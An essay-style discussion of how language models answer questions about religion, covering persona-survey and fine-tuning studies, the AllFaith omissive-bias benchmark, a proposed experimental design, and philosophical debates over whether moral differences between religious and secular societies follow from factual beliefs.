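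Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen's result comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters may have found a moderately positive answer about God safer than a dismissive one. This is plausible, but Czolgowski and Iyasele didn't test Qwen as it was before that stage. Qwen is also by far the smallest of the three models, which might have made it worse at using the details of a persona.

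### Correcting one country's answers

Czolgowski and Iyasele next tried to reduce the largest errors with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's existing ones unchanged. For Bielik and Qwen, they picked the five personas with the largest errors among those with samples large enough for reliable measurement. They then trained the models on those groups' most common answers to survey questions about subjects other than religion, so any improvement on the God question could not come from memorizing the answers to it.

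Before the training, Bielik's five worst personas were all American, and four of them were under 50. The training cut their distances by an average of 16.8 percent and also helped with Slovaks, whose answers resemble those of Americans. But it raised the distance for Chinese personas by an average of 50.2 percent and made 20 of the 23 worse. Afterwards, the five worst personas were all Chinese, and four were over 65. For Chinese men over 65 with little schooling, the distance more than tripled, to 0.439.

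Qwen's five worst personas were Chinese, and the training made four of them worse. Its answers for some older Chinese men rose even higher, although it had just been trained on answers from people like them. Its answers did match Americans' more closely after the training.

Czolgowski and Iyasele take Bielik's improvement as evidence that it learned how certain Americans answer questions in general and applied this to religion. That would be interesting because it would link answers about God to answers about politics and the family. A simpler explanation is that Bielik may just have learned to choose higher numbers, which would bring it closer to Americans and Slovaks and further from the Chinese. Czolgowski and Iyasele themselves describe the change as an upward shift that affected every country.

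A developer who retrains one shared model to suit a religious country may make it worse for a secular one, and an overall average can hide the damage. Across the 58 personas that weren't part of Bielik's training, the average change was small and not statistically significant, because gains in Slovakia offset much of the loss in China. A developer could avoid some of this harm by keeping a separate set of added parameters for each country.

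### Doubts about surveying a model

A model's survey answer may be less likely than a person's to reflect a stable opinion. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Tanise Ceron and colleagues, who found that models' answers to political questions change when researchers rephrase them or reorder the options. Czolgowski and Iyasele used one wording throughout, so they can't tell how much of their result depends on it.

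According to the same review, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that much of the apparent agreement between models and populations comes from models giving the most common answer. A model that always answered 10 for Americans would match the largest group and misrepresent everyone else. Giving a model a persona may not help much. Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier found that characteristics such as age, sex and education explain less than 10 percent of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective tasks. A retired teacher and her neighbor of the same age and education may disagree completely about God, and a model that has only those details can't distinguish between them.

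The language of the question also matters. The Economist's questions were in English, according to Newstream, so the map shows how the models answer English speakers. Il Post describes a separate study of 38 languages, which found that, for countries with little press freedom, answers in the local language agreed with the government more than answers in English did. If an Arabic answer about religion differs from an English one, the cause might be local belief, official doctrine, or censorship of the model's training texts.

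A scale designed for people may also not measure the same thing in a model. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of translation by Chinese and American models, cites warnings against applying human value scales to AI without establishing measurement invariance. For example, respect for authority and the importance of God tend to go together in people's answers, but this pattern may not hold for a chatbot.

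These doubts apply more strongly to exact positions than to the general direction. Different groups of researchers, using different models and questions, have found that models' own answers tend to be secular. *Value systems of artificial intelligence and university students*, for example, found that theoretical values ranked highest in language models, while religious values ranked highest among students. It recommends checking whether such rankings change with the model or the prompt.

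### Religion in answers to everyday questions

The AllFaith benchmark tests whether chatbots mention religion when asked how to save a marriage or get over a death, which are more typical requests than filling in a questionnaire. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark and defines "omissive bias" as a systematic failure to mention a relevant perspective. The researchers belong mainly to four American universities with religious affiliations: Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva.

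The benchmark has 150 questions, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" The researchers asked 27 models each question once, without telling them anything about the user. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then judged whether each answer mentioned a religious idea, practice or leader, and was supposed to count even a passing mention. The mean score was 0.084, so roughly one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

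That number doesn't show how often chatbots mention religion in ordinary conversation. About three-quarters of the 150 questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT, but the researchers had told AI models to keep only those where a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. Another 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials. Wingate and colleagues then chose the 150 from a larger set of 343 because they showed the greatest mismatch between what people expected and what models did.

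Wingate and colleagues asked 1,125 Americans to rate ten questions each. For each question, participants imagined a conversation between two ordinary people and rated whether they would expect the answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was about 3, or "maybe". Because participants were judging a conversation between people, the ratings don't show whether they would want a chatbot to mention religion. More religious participants also expected more religious references, so a survey in another country would probably produce a different standard.

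The judging raises a further problem. In one of the paper's main examples, a user who has made many mistakes in the past year asks what to do. GPT-5.4 recommends separating what can still be fixed from what can't, apologizing to people the user has hurt, and, if the mistakes involve serious harm, talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor." The researchers present this as an answer with no religious content, although "spiritual advisor" seems to meet their own standard for a passing mention.

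Their other main example is "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered that it is about 13.8 billion years old and described the evidence. Wingate and colleagues count this as an omission because the answer leaves out creation narratives and the theological importance of origins. But GPT-5.4 followed OpenAI's rule for factual questions. It could have added a belief report, such as "some religious communities believe that the universe is only a few thousand years old", which would be true but wouldn't help someone who only wanted the age. If a developer raised the model's benchmark score by making the age sound less certain, the model would become less accurate.

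The paper's accounts of where religion appears also seem to conflict. The results section gives higher scores for questions about grief and happiness, and lower ones for questions about meaning, purpose and ethics. The abstract and discussion describe almost the opposite pattern, with models mentioning religion more readily when the subject is death, truth or the meaning of life, and less when it is grief, marriage or addiction. The National Catholic Reporter repeated the claim that models leave religion out of answers about grief and major decisions. The discussion uses different category names from the results section, so its figures may come from a different version of the question set. Choosing questions for their mismatch could also have changed the pattern by removing existential questions on which the models had already mentioned religion. Neither account is reliable until the researchers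 explain the difference.

A chatbot can favor religious people and still leave religion out of its answers, for example by never suggesting that someone call a rabbi. Wingate and colleagues don't claim that such omissions show hostility to religion. In related tests that the National Catholic Reporter describes, the same consortium found at least one case of positive bias toward Catholics, Protestants, Jews and Muslims alongside negative bias toward atheism.

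### Imitating a believer and advising one

Even if these measurements were perfect, they wouldn't show whether models and religious societies differ in values or in circumstances. In the studies that name a country, the model mostly has to imitate someone who lives there. An atheist novelist can write convincing dialogue for a nun without sharing her faith or advising anyone to enter a convent. Similarly, a model that answers 10 for a devout woman in Cairo has predicted her answer correctly, but it hasn't had to reason from her beliefs or change its own principles.

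Cultural prompting has a model reproduce other people's A, in the notation A = f(V, C). The model may do this by recalling that people in Egypt call God very important, without working out what follows from any belief about God. So if prompting brings the model's answers closer to those of Egyptian respondents, that doesn't show that the model previously lacked information about their beliefs, or that it would use such information when giving advice.

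Models can also be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by Nicole Meister and colleagues in which models could describe the spread of opinion in a group but often failed to reproduce it when they answered as its members. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) similarly reports that models can recognize a user's culture without taking it into account in their answers.

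Advice depends on details that a national average leaves out. Suppose a woman in a mostly Catholic town asks a chatbot whether to divorce a husband who has gambled away their savings. If the chatbot imitates her neighbors, it may give her the opinion she was hoping to avoid. The average local answer on divorce might help her predict how her parents will react, but it doesn't show whether she believes her marriage vows still bind her, or whether she believes in God at all.

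*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study on mental health, comes closer to testing advice. It compares models' responses to the same information in English and Chinese. In English, the models rated depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend that a friend see a therapist. Cultural prompts, which told a model it was "an average human being born in China and living in China", also affected some models' assessments. The change in advice could have at least three causes, all of which would produce the same answer. A model might associate Chinese with places where therapists are hard to find, which would be a difference in circumstances. It might give more weight to keeping problems within the family, which would be a difference in values. Or it might repeat what Chinese texts usually recommend.

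The AllFaith results have the same range of possible explanations. When a chatbot suggests a therapist but not a pastor, its training may have prioritized secular help, or it may have no evidence that the user has a pastor. Wingate and colleagues tested the models without any information about who was asking, and they leave for future work whether models adapt when told that a user is religious.

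### A test with four conditions

An experiment could separate the effect of a country's name from the effect of its people's beliefs. Researchers would choose moral questions that don't mention religion, such as whether a couple who no longer love each other may divorce. They would ask the model to judge the case by its own principles instead of answering as a local person. The prompt would include the country's name, a belief report, both, or neither. The belief report might be "most people in this community believe that God punishes people after death for ending a marriage". The researchers would measure how far the model's answers were from those of the country's survey respondents.

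The table gives invented Wasserstein distances for two possible outcomes.

| Information the model receives | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Country only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Belief report only | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.19 |

In outcome A, the belief report closes the gap about as well as the country's name does, and adding the name makes little further difference. This would support the idea that the model's principles lead to something like the local judgment once it has the local belief. In outcome B, the belief report barely narrows the gap, so the country's name must be bringing in other information, such as the law on divorce, the poverty of divorced women, or the survey results themselves.

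The gap might also stay at 0.40 in every condition. That could mean that the model's principles favor divorce whatever people believe about punishment after death, or that the model did not use the information. Asking it to explain the belief's consequences before it answers would help distinguish these cases. If the gap closed only when the model had both pieces of information, the belief might matter in combination with some local fact.

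The studies above cover only part of this design. The Economist's test and AllFaith gave the models neither a country nor a belief. Tao and colleagues added a country, and Czolgowski and Iyasele added a country and personal characteristics, but both studies asked the models to imitate people. The World Values Survey's questions about religious belief could supply some material for the missing conditions. Researchers would need to repeat the test with several wordings and languages, because other studies have found the answers unstable. They would also need to avoid wording that presents the local answer as the right one, which would give the models a norm as well as a belief.

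A smaller gap wouldn't always mean better advice. If the couple don't share the majority's belief, a good adviser might mention how their neighbors will react and recommend the same thing as before. A further version of the test should therefore state what the couple believe. The results would show only how a model uses a belief, so finding out whether people in that country oppose divorce because of the belief would require evidence about people.

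The hardest problem is that religious language might prompt the model to imitate the people who usually use it. Texts that mention divine punishment often come from people who disapprove of divorce, so a model could pick up their disapproval without reasoning from the belief. Researchers could check for this by inventing a doctrine with an unusual consequence. They might tell the model that a family believes a dead man's soul stays trapped in his body until the body is burned, and ask whether the family should bury or cremate him. A model that reasons from the belief should recommend cremation. If it recommends burial because devout families usually choose that, it has responded to the family's religiosity and ignored what they believe.

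## Whether moral differences follow from religious beliefs about the world

Premise 3 of the argument for supplying religion as context is that the moral differences between religious and secular societies follow from beliefs about how the world is. If this is true, someone who came to share a community's beliefs about the soul would also adopt many of its judgments about funerals, food and marriage, without gaining any new values. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about this since at least the 1930s, mostly because they wanted to know how deep moral disagreement between cultures goes.

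### Shared values and different beliefs

The psychologist Karl Duncker made the case for the premise in 1939, in a critique of ethical relativism. Relativists had pointed out that some groups approve of acts that others condemn. Duncker asked whether the groups were judging the same act. As Ragsdale recounts in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, Duncker considered an act's "situational meaning", the relevant features of the situation as the person acting understands it. His main example was lending at interest. In biblical times it was a sin, and most borrowers needed the money to live, so charging interest exploited their need. In a capitalist economy, borrowers mostly use loans to make a profit, and interest gives the lender a share. Duncker concluded that people had judged two different kinds of lending by the same ethical principle.

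In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, the philosopher James Rachels (1999) applies the same reasoning to religion. He imagines a society whose people refuse to eat cows, even when short of food, because they believe that after death human souls enter the bodies of animals, especially cows, and that any cow could therefore be someone's grandmother. Rachels observes that we also think it wrong to eat a grandmother and disagree with them only about whether the cow is one. In the notation A = f(V, C), the two societies have the same values, V.

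Rachels treats physical hardship in the same way. Early explorers reported that Inuit families, whom he calls Eskimos, often killed newborn babies. Rachels argues that they cared for their children as much as anyone does, but mothers nursed each child for four years or more and could carry only one baby while traveling to find food. Families killed a baby only as a last resort, and childless couples often adopted babies whose parents could not feed them. For Rachels, a belief about souls and a shortage of food can both explain a strange custom without any difference in values. The argument for supplying religion as context depends on this parallel between beliefs and physical conditions.

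The cow example shows that a belief could explain a moral difference, but Rachels doesn't name any society that reasons this way. We could test the explanation in a real society. If people there think souls enter goats as often as cows, they should be equally reluctant to eat goats. If they eat goat but refuse beef, they must have some other reason for sparing cows.

Rachels also begins his chapter with a story that casts doubt on the shared principle. The Greek historian Herodotus told how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, how much he would have to pay them to eat their fathers' bodies. They said no sum would be enough. The Callatians, who ate their dead fathers, were just as horrified at the idea of burning them. So the Callatians would not have accepted "don't eat Grandma" without qualification. The two groups might still have shared a vaguer principle, such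 as "honor the dead", but their different ways of applying it need not have come from different factual beliefs. A Greek and a Callatian could agree about everything that happens to a body when it is burned or eaten and still disagree about which treatment honors a father.

Duncker could answer that burning a body had a different meaning for each people. That may well be true, but meaning in his sense covers factual beliefs and can also include what an act expresses, such as respect or contempt. Premise 3 depends on the narrower claim that the difference comes from factual beliefs.

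### The widow who ate fish

The best-known dispute over a real case began with a test for moral judgments. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel set out to show that young children distinguish morality from convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the test. A researcher tells a child about one child pushing another off a swing, then asks whether this is wrong and whether it would still be wrong if the principal allowed it or if it happened in another country. Turiel counts the judgment as moral if the child answers yes each time, and as conventional if the wrongness depends on local rules, as with wearing pajamas to school. Most children make this distinction by age four, and they usually mention harm when they explain why a moral wrong is wrong. Turiel concluded that moral judgments concern harm, justice and rights.

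The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller challenged this conclusion in 1987. For their study, reprinted online as *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012), they interviewed adults and children aged 5 to 13 in India and the United States. The Indian participants came from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in the orthodox Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar, and the Americans from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, the neighborhood around the University of Chicago.

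The researchers described short cases and asked questions similar to Turiel's. In one case, a man kicks a dog sleeping on the road, which both groups called a moral wrong. In another, a widow eats fish two or three times a week. In a third, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with what the widow or the son did. The Indian participants judged both acts to be serious wrongs, and their other answers suggested that they saw the wrongs as moral. Since nobody seemed to suffer harm or injustice in these two cases, Shweder and his colleagues argued that morality in Bhubaneswar covers much more than Turiel's definition allows.

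Turiel replied the same year, with Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig, that the Indian participants did see harm in these acts. Their explanation of the widow's case can be written as an argument:

1. Fish is a "hot" food that stimulates sexual appetite.
2. A widow who eats it regularly might therefore have sex.
3. This would offend her dead husband's spirit and lead to great suffering.
4. Nobody should cause great suffering for the sake of a meal.

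On this reading, people in Chicago would also accept the fourth statement, but they approve of the widow's meal because they don't believe the first three. The same reading applies to the son's case, because people in Bhubaneswar believed that a father's soul would not receive salvation if his son ate chicken the day after the father's death. Shweder himself had recorded this belief in a 1985 paper with Miller, so Turiel and his colleagues did not invent it to defend their theory.

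This is the strongest real example in favor of premise 3. It leaves room for doubt, because people can hold a belief that would justify a judgment but make the judgment for another reason. A neighbor who has always known that widows don't eat fish may disapprove immediately when one does, and mention the husband's spirit only when an interviewer asks why.

The third statement also seems to depend on a value. A dead husband who wanted his wife to be happy would have no reason to take offense if she found someone else. He takes offense because he thinks she still owes him fidelity, and the people who expect him to take offense probably think so too. An American who became convinced that the dead watch the living might still decide a jealous husband has no right to control what his widow eats.

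Shweder's answer draws on moral ideas that Turiel's definition leaves out. In later work he and his colleagues described three ethics: autonomy, which includes harm and rights; community, which includes duty and loyalty; and divinity, which includes purity and the sacred order. On this account, a widow who eats fish fails in her duty to her husband and in the purity expected of her. Her husband's suffering would then result from the wrong and need not be what makes it wrong. It is also unclear whether "purity" is a description of the widow or already a moral judgment of her.

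In 1991 Shweder wrote that a relativist should gather detail about other people's objectives, premises and meanings until their conduct makes sense. Ragsdale thinks this advice weakens Shweder's case for relativism, because a society's premises may explain its customs without any basic difference in values. But Shweder's list includes objectives as well as premises. If we can make sense of the widow's neighbors only by learning their objectives for marriage, we have learned about their values.

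More specific questions could help separate the two readings. Researchers could ask about a ninety-year-old widow who eats fish but is too ill to have sex, or about a widower who eats fish. If people condemn the meal because of what it might lead to, they should object less when the old woman eats it. They should also object when the widower eats it, provided they think his wife's spirit would be offended too. If they still condemn the old woman and excuse the widower, the expected suffering doesn't explain their view.

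### Changing the belief

Another approach is to change the belief and see whether the judgment changes. Suppose each group rates how wrong the widow's meal is on a scale from 0 to 10, once assuming that her husband's spirit would suffer and once assuming that it would not. The ratings below are invented.

| Who is judging | The spirit would suffer | The spirit would not suffer |
|---|---|---|
| People in Bhubaneswar | 9 | 4 |
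| People in Chicago | 3 | 1 |

Each group normally makes its own assumption, so the gap between them is 9 − 1 = 8 points. When people in Bhubaneswar set the belief aside, their rating falls by 5 points, which suggests the belief explains most of the gap, but the rating in Chicago rises by only 2 points when people there adopt it, which suggests it explains a quarter. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the belief has more effect on people who already think a widow owes her husband fidelity.

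A developer's position is more like that of the people in Chicago, because the developer adds a belief to principles the system already has. Even if everyone in Bhubaneswar would stop objecting to the widow eating fish after losing their belief in the spirit, a chatbot given that belief might still approve of her meal. Premise 3 is therefore more useful to a developer if adding the belief to the system's principles produces the local judgment. Evidence that the judgment would disappear without the belief isn't enough.

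In a 1991 experiment of this kind, the psychologist Cecilia Wainryb asked children, adolescents and young adults about acts such as a father spanking a son who misbehaves. Some people believe that spanking teaches a child something, and others don't. When Wainryb asked participants to suppose the opposite of what they believed, their judgments of the spanking tended to change, but their general view of hurting children did not. This is good evidence that people who share a moral principle can disagree about an act because their factual beliefs differ. But people who argue about spanking usually share the aim of raising the child well. The widow's neighbors and the people of Chicago may not share an equally specific aim for a marriage.

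In the same year Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Wainryb published interviews with American high school and college students about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest. Many who objected to abortion said it harms the unborn child, and many who objected to pornography said it causes harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these beliefs to the Hindu belief about chicken, because people who hold them see harm where others don't.

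The comparison is less simple for abortion. Ragsdale applies Duncker's method to it and thinks the two sides often disagree about whether the fetus is a fully human being. The belief that a soul enters the body at conception is a belief about what happens in the world. But two people can agree on every stage of embryonic development and on whether souls exist, and still disagree about when a human being acquires a right to life, which is a difference in values rather than a factual disagreement.

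The students' answers about incest fit the premise badly. A substantial number said that incest would be wrong in any country and whatever the law allowed, which is the pattern Turiel counts as moral. Yet they typically appealed to custom, or said that incest violated psychological normality, the biological order or the religious order, rather than mentioning harm, justice or rights. Turiel and his colleagues chose to reserve the word "moral" for clearer cases, but changing the label doesn't help a developer, because a system that used only a principle against harm would still need another value to reach the students' conclusion.

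### Wrongs without an obvious victim

If premise 3 depends on beliefs about harm, acts that people condemn while agreeing that nobody gets hurt are a problem for it. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) looked for such acts. In one of their stories, a car kills a family's dog in front of their house, and the family cooks and eats the dog. They asked participants who was hurt and how, rather than assuming that participants saw the act as harmless.

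The participants came from Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and the poorer, less westernized Recife. People in Recife were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat the acts as moral wrongs. But social class made a much bigger difference than city, and poorer participants condemned the acts more often in all three cities. The study is therefore weak evidence for any explanation based only on local culture. Haidt and his colleagues also asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, but people punish breaches of convention too. Unlike Turiel's test, the study didn't ask whether an authority could make the act acceptable.

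Researchers can also misjudge which acts other people see as harmless. The philosopher Shaun Nichols described a dinner guest who spits into his own glass of water before drinking it. Participants tended to think this was wrong even if the host allowed it, which Nichols attributed to disgust. When Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009, they asked whether the spitting negatively affected anyone. Seventy-one percent of participants thought it affected the other guests, and those participants were more likely to condemn it despite the host's permission. At least part of the apparent rule against disgusting behavior was therefore an unstated belief that the act affected other people.

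Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues dealt with both problems in studies published in 2016 and 2020. They asked participants whether acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or defecating in a Buddhist temple harmed anyone, along with questions close to Turiel's own. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts that they themselves called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the wider question as unresolved because few studies have been this careful. If the result holds, a developer who supplied an AI with only the local beliefs about who suffers would not reproduce some of the local judgments.

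A belief about the world may affect a moral judgment even when it isn't a belief about harm. In 2014 Joshua Rottman, Deborah Kelemen and Liane Young asked American adults to read obituaries of people who had died by suicide or homicide. The more harm participants saw in a homicide, the more they condemned it. Perceived harm didn't explain their judgments of suicide in the same way. They condemned suicide more when they thought it had tainted the dead person's soul, and also when the obituary disgusted them more.

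Premise 3 would predict the link with the soul, since people who believed something about the soul made a different moral judgment. However, the pattern appeared among participants with quite different religious and political views, so a stated religious doctrine can't be the whole explanation. "Suicide taints the soul" also may not be a purely factual belief, since someone may say it because she already condemns suicide.

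The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that nearly all moral judgments are based on perceived harm and that people disagree about who is vulnerable to it. In research on American politics, Gray and his colleagues include the divine, such as God and sacred things, among the possible victims. Conservatives tend to see the divine as more vulnerable than liberals do. On this account, someone who condemns blasphemy and someone who doesn't object to it could both accept that we shouldn't hurt the vulnerable.

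Gray's proposal would rescue a version of premise 3, but it requires people who condemn blasphemy to believe that it harms God. Many theologians have taught that nothing can injure God, and a believer who hates blasphemy may agree with them. She might say that blasphemy is wrong because God deserves reverence, which doesn't imply that God suffers. Gray's own experiments also suggest that people who see an act as wrong readily perceive a victim. If so, a belief about harm can come after the judgment it appears to justify. The widow's neighbors might first think that she shouldn't eat fish and then find it easy to believe that her husband's spirit suffers.

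### Moral differences without a factual difference

Philosophers have a related reason to ask which moral disagreements come from factual ones. Moral realists hold that moral questions have objectively correct answers, and persistent disagreement challenges that view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call the realists' usual replies "defusing explanations." Realists who give these explanations attribute a disagreement to some limitation of the people involved, such as ignorance or faulty reasoning, and claim that most of those people would agree if they were fully rational and knew all the relevant nonmoral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist even under those conditions.

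Premise 3 offers a similar explanation but requires less knowledge. A realist expects people to agree once they know the truth, so in the widow's case the realist would have to know whether her husband's spirit exists. A developer needs to know only what each side would conclude if both held the same belief, true or not. For the explanation to hold, the fact in dispute must bear on the act, given a principle that both groups accept, and the moral difference must shrink when they make the same factual assumption. Two groups can disagree about both a fact and an act without meeting these conditions.

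The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a case that would fail this test. He complained that most anthropologists described strange customs without recording how much those customs depended on religious or other factual beliefs. So he studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest himself and published the results in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long. An informant told him that nobody objected.

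Many white Americans would have found the game cruel, and Brandt tried hard to find a belief that would explain the difference. His informants didn't think that animals were unable to feel pain. They also didn't think that the birds would be rewarded in the afterlife for their suffering, which is the sort of religious belief a defender of premise 3 would hope to find. So he concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

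An unsuccessful search can't prove that no relevant belief exists, and the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubts that an outsider could establish this at all. Like Duncker, she argues that acts have meanings specific to their culture, so we can't be sure that the Hopi and Brandt were judging the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that careful interviews can support confident conclusions, and that if they can't, neither side can appeal to the evidence. This reply also applies to premise 3, because if Brandt couldn't know what the bird game meant to the Hopi, then Turiel couldn't know what fish meant to a widow in Bhubaneswar.

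Doris and Plakias support Brandt with a case from the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied a "culture of honor" among white Southerners, in which a man must answer an insult, with violence if necessary. In one experiment, the researchers sent employers around the country a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and in the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies that Nisbett and his colleagues assessed, Southern employers were more sympathetic than Northern ones about the killing, but responses to the theft did not differ by region.

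Both groups of employers read the same letter, and it is hard to name a fact that only one group knew. The Southerners may have believed that ignoring an insult invites worse treatment, which would once have been a reasonable belief. Nisbett and Cohen trace the culture of honor to herding communities in Britain, where animals were easy to steal and the law offered little protection, so a reputation for violence was useful. Herding has almost disappeared from the South and police are now widely available, but the attitudes remain. This resembles the man who stops believing in the soul but still opposes cremation. Local conditions may have produced a moral view that no longer depends on them.

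Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser question this evidence because Southerners and Northerners may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence after an insult. They prefer a study by Linda Abarbanell and Hauser in the Mexican state of Chiapas. Rural Mayan people there judged causing harm by acting no worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. Urban Mayan people nearby and Western internet users thought acting was substantially worse. The compared cases involve the same harm, so a disagreement about how much harm occurs wouldn't explain the difference.

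The lending and spanking examples are still good evidence that some moral differences depend on factual ones. But a difference in religious belief doesn't mean that the underlying values are shared. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* makes a similar criticism of realists, arguing that they rely on an agreement about moral values that doesn't exist. A developer would have to check each judgment separately, because the results for funerals might not apply to divorce.

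### From "God forbids it" to "do not do it"

Many religious judgments don't depend on a prediction about suffering. A believer may say simply that God forbids cremation. Suppose a developer gives this belief to a system that is advising a family about a funeral. "God forbids cremation" is a claim about what God has commanded, and it doesn't logically imply that the family should bury their father. The argument needs another premise:

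1. God forbids cremation.
2. People ought to do what God commands.
3. So the family ought not to cremate their father.

The second statement is a moral principle. If the system already accepts it, the developer only has to supply the belief about the command. If it doesn't, the developer has to add the principle too, and can no longer claim to have left the system's values unchanged.

To find out whether an atheist accepts the principle that we ought to obey God's commands, we have to ask what she thinks people ought to do if there really were a God who gave commands. A defender of premise 3 might say that everyone accepts the principle as a conditional: if there is a God who gives commands, we ought to obey them. An atheist can agree to this because she thinks there is no such God and the principle never applies. But on those grounds she could equally agree that if there is such a God, we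 ought to ignore the commands, because standard logic counts a conditional with a false first part as true.

People disagree about whether a god's command settles what they ought to do. In 1865 the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that no power could compel him to worship a being who wasn't good in the ordinary human sense, even if the being sent him to hell for refusing. Mill could have accepted that such a being had forbidden cremation and still denied that this settled what he ought to do. A Christian might reply that a perfectly good God would never give a command that Mill could reasonably reject. That reply supports obedience by adding a belief about God's goodness.

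Believers may in fact have several reasons for obeying God, and people outside the faith would accept some of them more readily than others.

| Why the believer obeys | Principle behind the reason | Would people outside the faith share the principle? |
|---|---|---|
| God punishes disobedience | Avoid severe and lasting suffering | Most would |
| God knows what is best for us and wants it | Follow reliable advice from someone who cares about you | Most would |
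| God created us and gives us everything we have | Obey those to whom you owe everything | Many would accept gratitude but not unlimited obedience |
| God's commands bind us in themselves | Obey God for no further reason | Usually only people who already hold a religious view of duty |

For the first two reasons, the comparison with the desert city's water supply works fairly well. If a doctor who knew everything and wished her patients well told them to avoid a food, most people would avoid it, and someone who believes that God is like this doctor can obey God for the same reason. But the developer would have to supply the whole belief, including the claim that God knows what is best and wants it. Given only "God forbids cremation", the system would have no reason to recommend burial.

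The last reason is different, because the commitment to obey is itself a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral psychology describes a similar possibility in the debate about selfishness and altruism: people may have an ultimate desire to obey God's commandments, wanting to obey for its own sake. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues call motives of this general kind "principlism". A system with the same information about God's commands as such a believer would still lack her reason for following them.

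Concern with divine commands also seems to vary with upbringing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it among the concerns that people can acquire as they develop. It adds that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong but disagree about using force when an authority orders it. This makes it risky to assume that people who agreed on who had issued an order would all give it the same weight, although disagreement about human authorities doesn't prove disagreement about God.

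Turiel's question about authority could help identify a believer's reason. An interviewer might ask a woman who opposes cremation whether it would be acceptable if God had permitted it. If she says it would still be wrong, God's command isn't the source of her view, and a developer who cited the command would have given the system the wrong reason. If she says it would be acceptable, her judgment depends on the command. The interviewer could then ask whether she would still obey a command to bury the dead if she knew that God would neither reward nor punish anyone and that nobody would be better off. If she would, fear of punishment and trust in God's advice can't fully explain her obedience.

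Believers who share a doctrine can disagree about what to do. Quakers have traditionally refused to fight in wars, while many other Christians accept that some wars are just, although both groups read the same commandment against killing. Belief in the same God and the same commandment can't explain why one person enlists and another refuses. Wainryb, in *Moral lives across cultures*, argues more generally that people within a culture disagree about the meaning and value of their experiences and sometimes resist the norms around them.

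A defender of premise 3 can answer that the two Christians hold different beliefs once we describe them fully. One believes that God forbids all killing, and the other that God forbids only unjust killing. This may be right, but it changes what the developer has to supply. A broad belief, such as "God exists and gave us the commandments", leaves the question of war open. To get the Quaker's answer, the developer has to write something like "God forbids people to fight in any war". Given a principle of obeying God, that belief has the same practical effect as the supplied norm "do not fight in any war". The belief could also rest on a moral judgment that its defenders made when they interpreted the commandment. The second Christian thinks that just and unjust wars differ in more than what God has said about them, so even his account of the command depends on his view of justice.

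## Whether religious belief is held the way factual belief is held

The Quaker and the Christian soldier disagree about what God has commanded. A developer who treats this as a difference in their circumstances relies on premise 2, that religious commitments are beliefs about how the world is. What believers say seems to fit this premise, since "the soul survives death" describes something that either happens or doesn't. But people can relate to the same idea in different ways, which philosophers call attitudes. One woman thinks it will rain, another hopes it will, and a third assumes it will, just to be safe, and takes an umbrella. If believers take one attitude to the water level and another to the soul, a developer who lists both as circumstances has recorded what they believe but left out their attitude to it.

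### Religious credence

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks many believers take an attitude to religious ideas that differs from factual belief. He calls it "religious credence" in a 2014 paper and in his book *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), though many philosophers use "credence" to mean a degree of confidence. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the contrast with a belief about beer in the fridge and the doctrine that God is a trinity.

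| | Factual belief: there is beer in the fridge | Religious credence: God is a trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | You can't help believing it once you have seen the beer | In some sense, you choose it |
| Evidence | You stop believing it when you find the fridge empty | Contrary evidence doesn't normally remove it |
| Action | It guides you whenever the beer matters | It guides you mainly in religious settings |
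| Other attitudes | If you imagine a guest opening the fridge, you imagine her noticing the beer | You don't change your understanding of logic to fit it |

Someone who has both attitudes works with two maps of the world. She might factually believe that the Earth is billions of years old and have a religious credence that it is under a million years old. On this theory she isn't being irrational, because she uses the two maps for different purposes.

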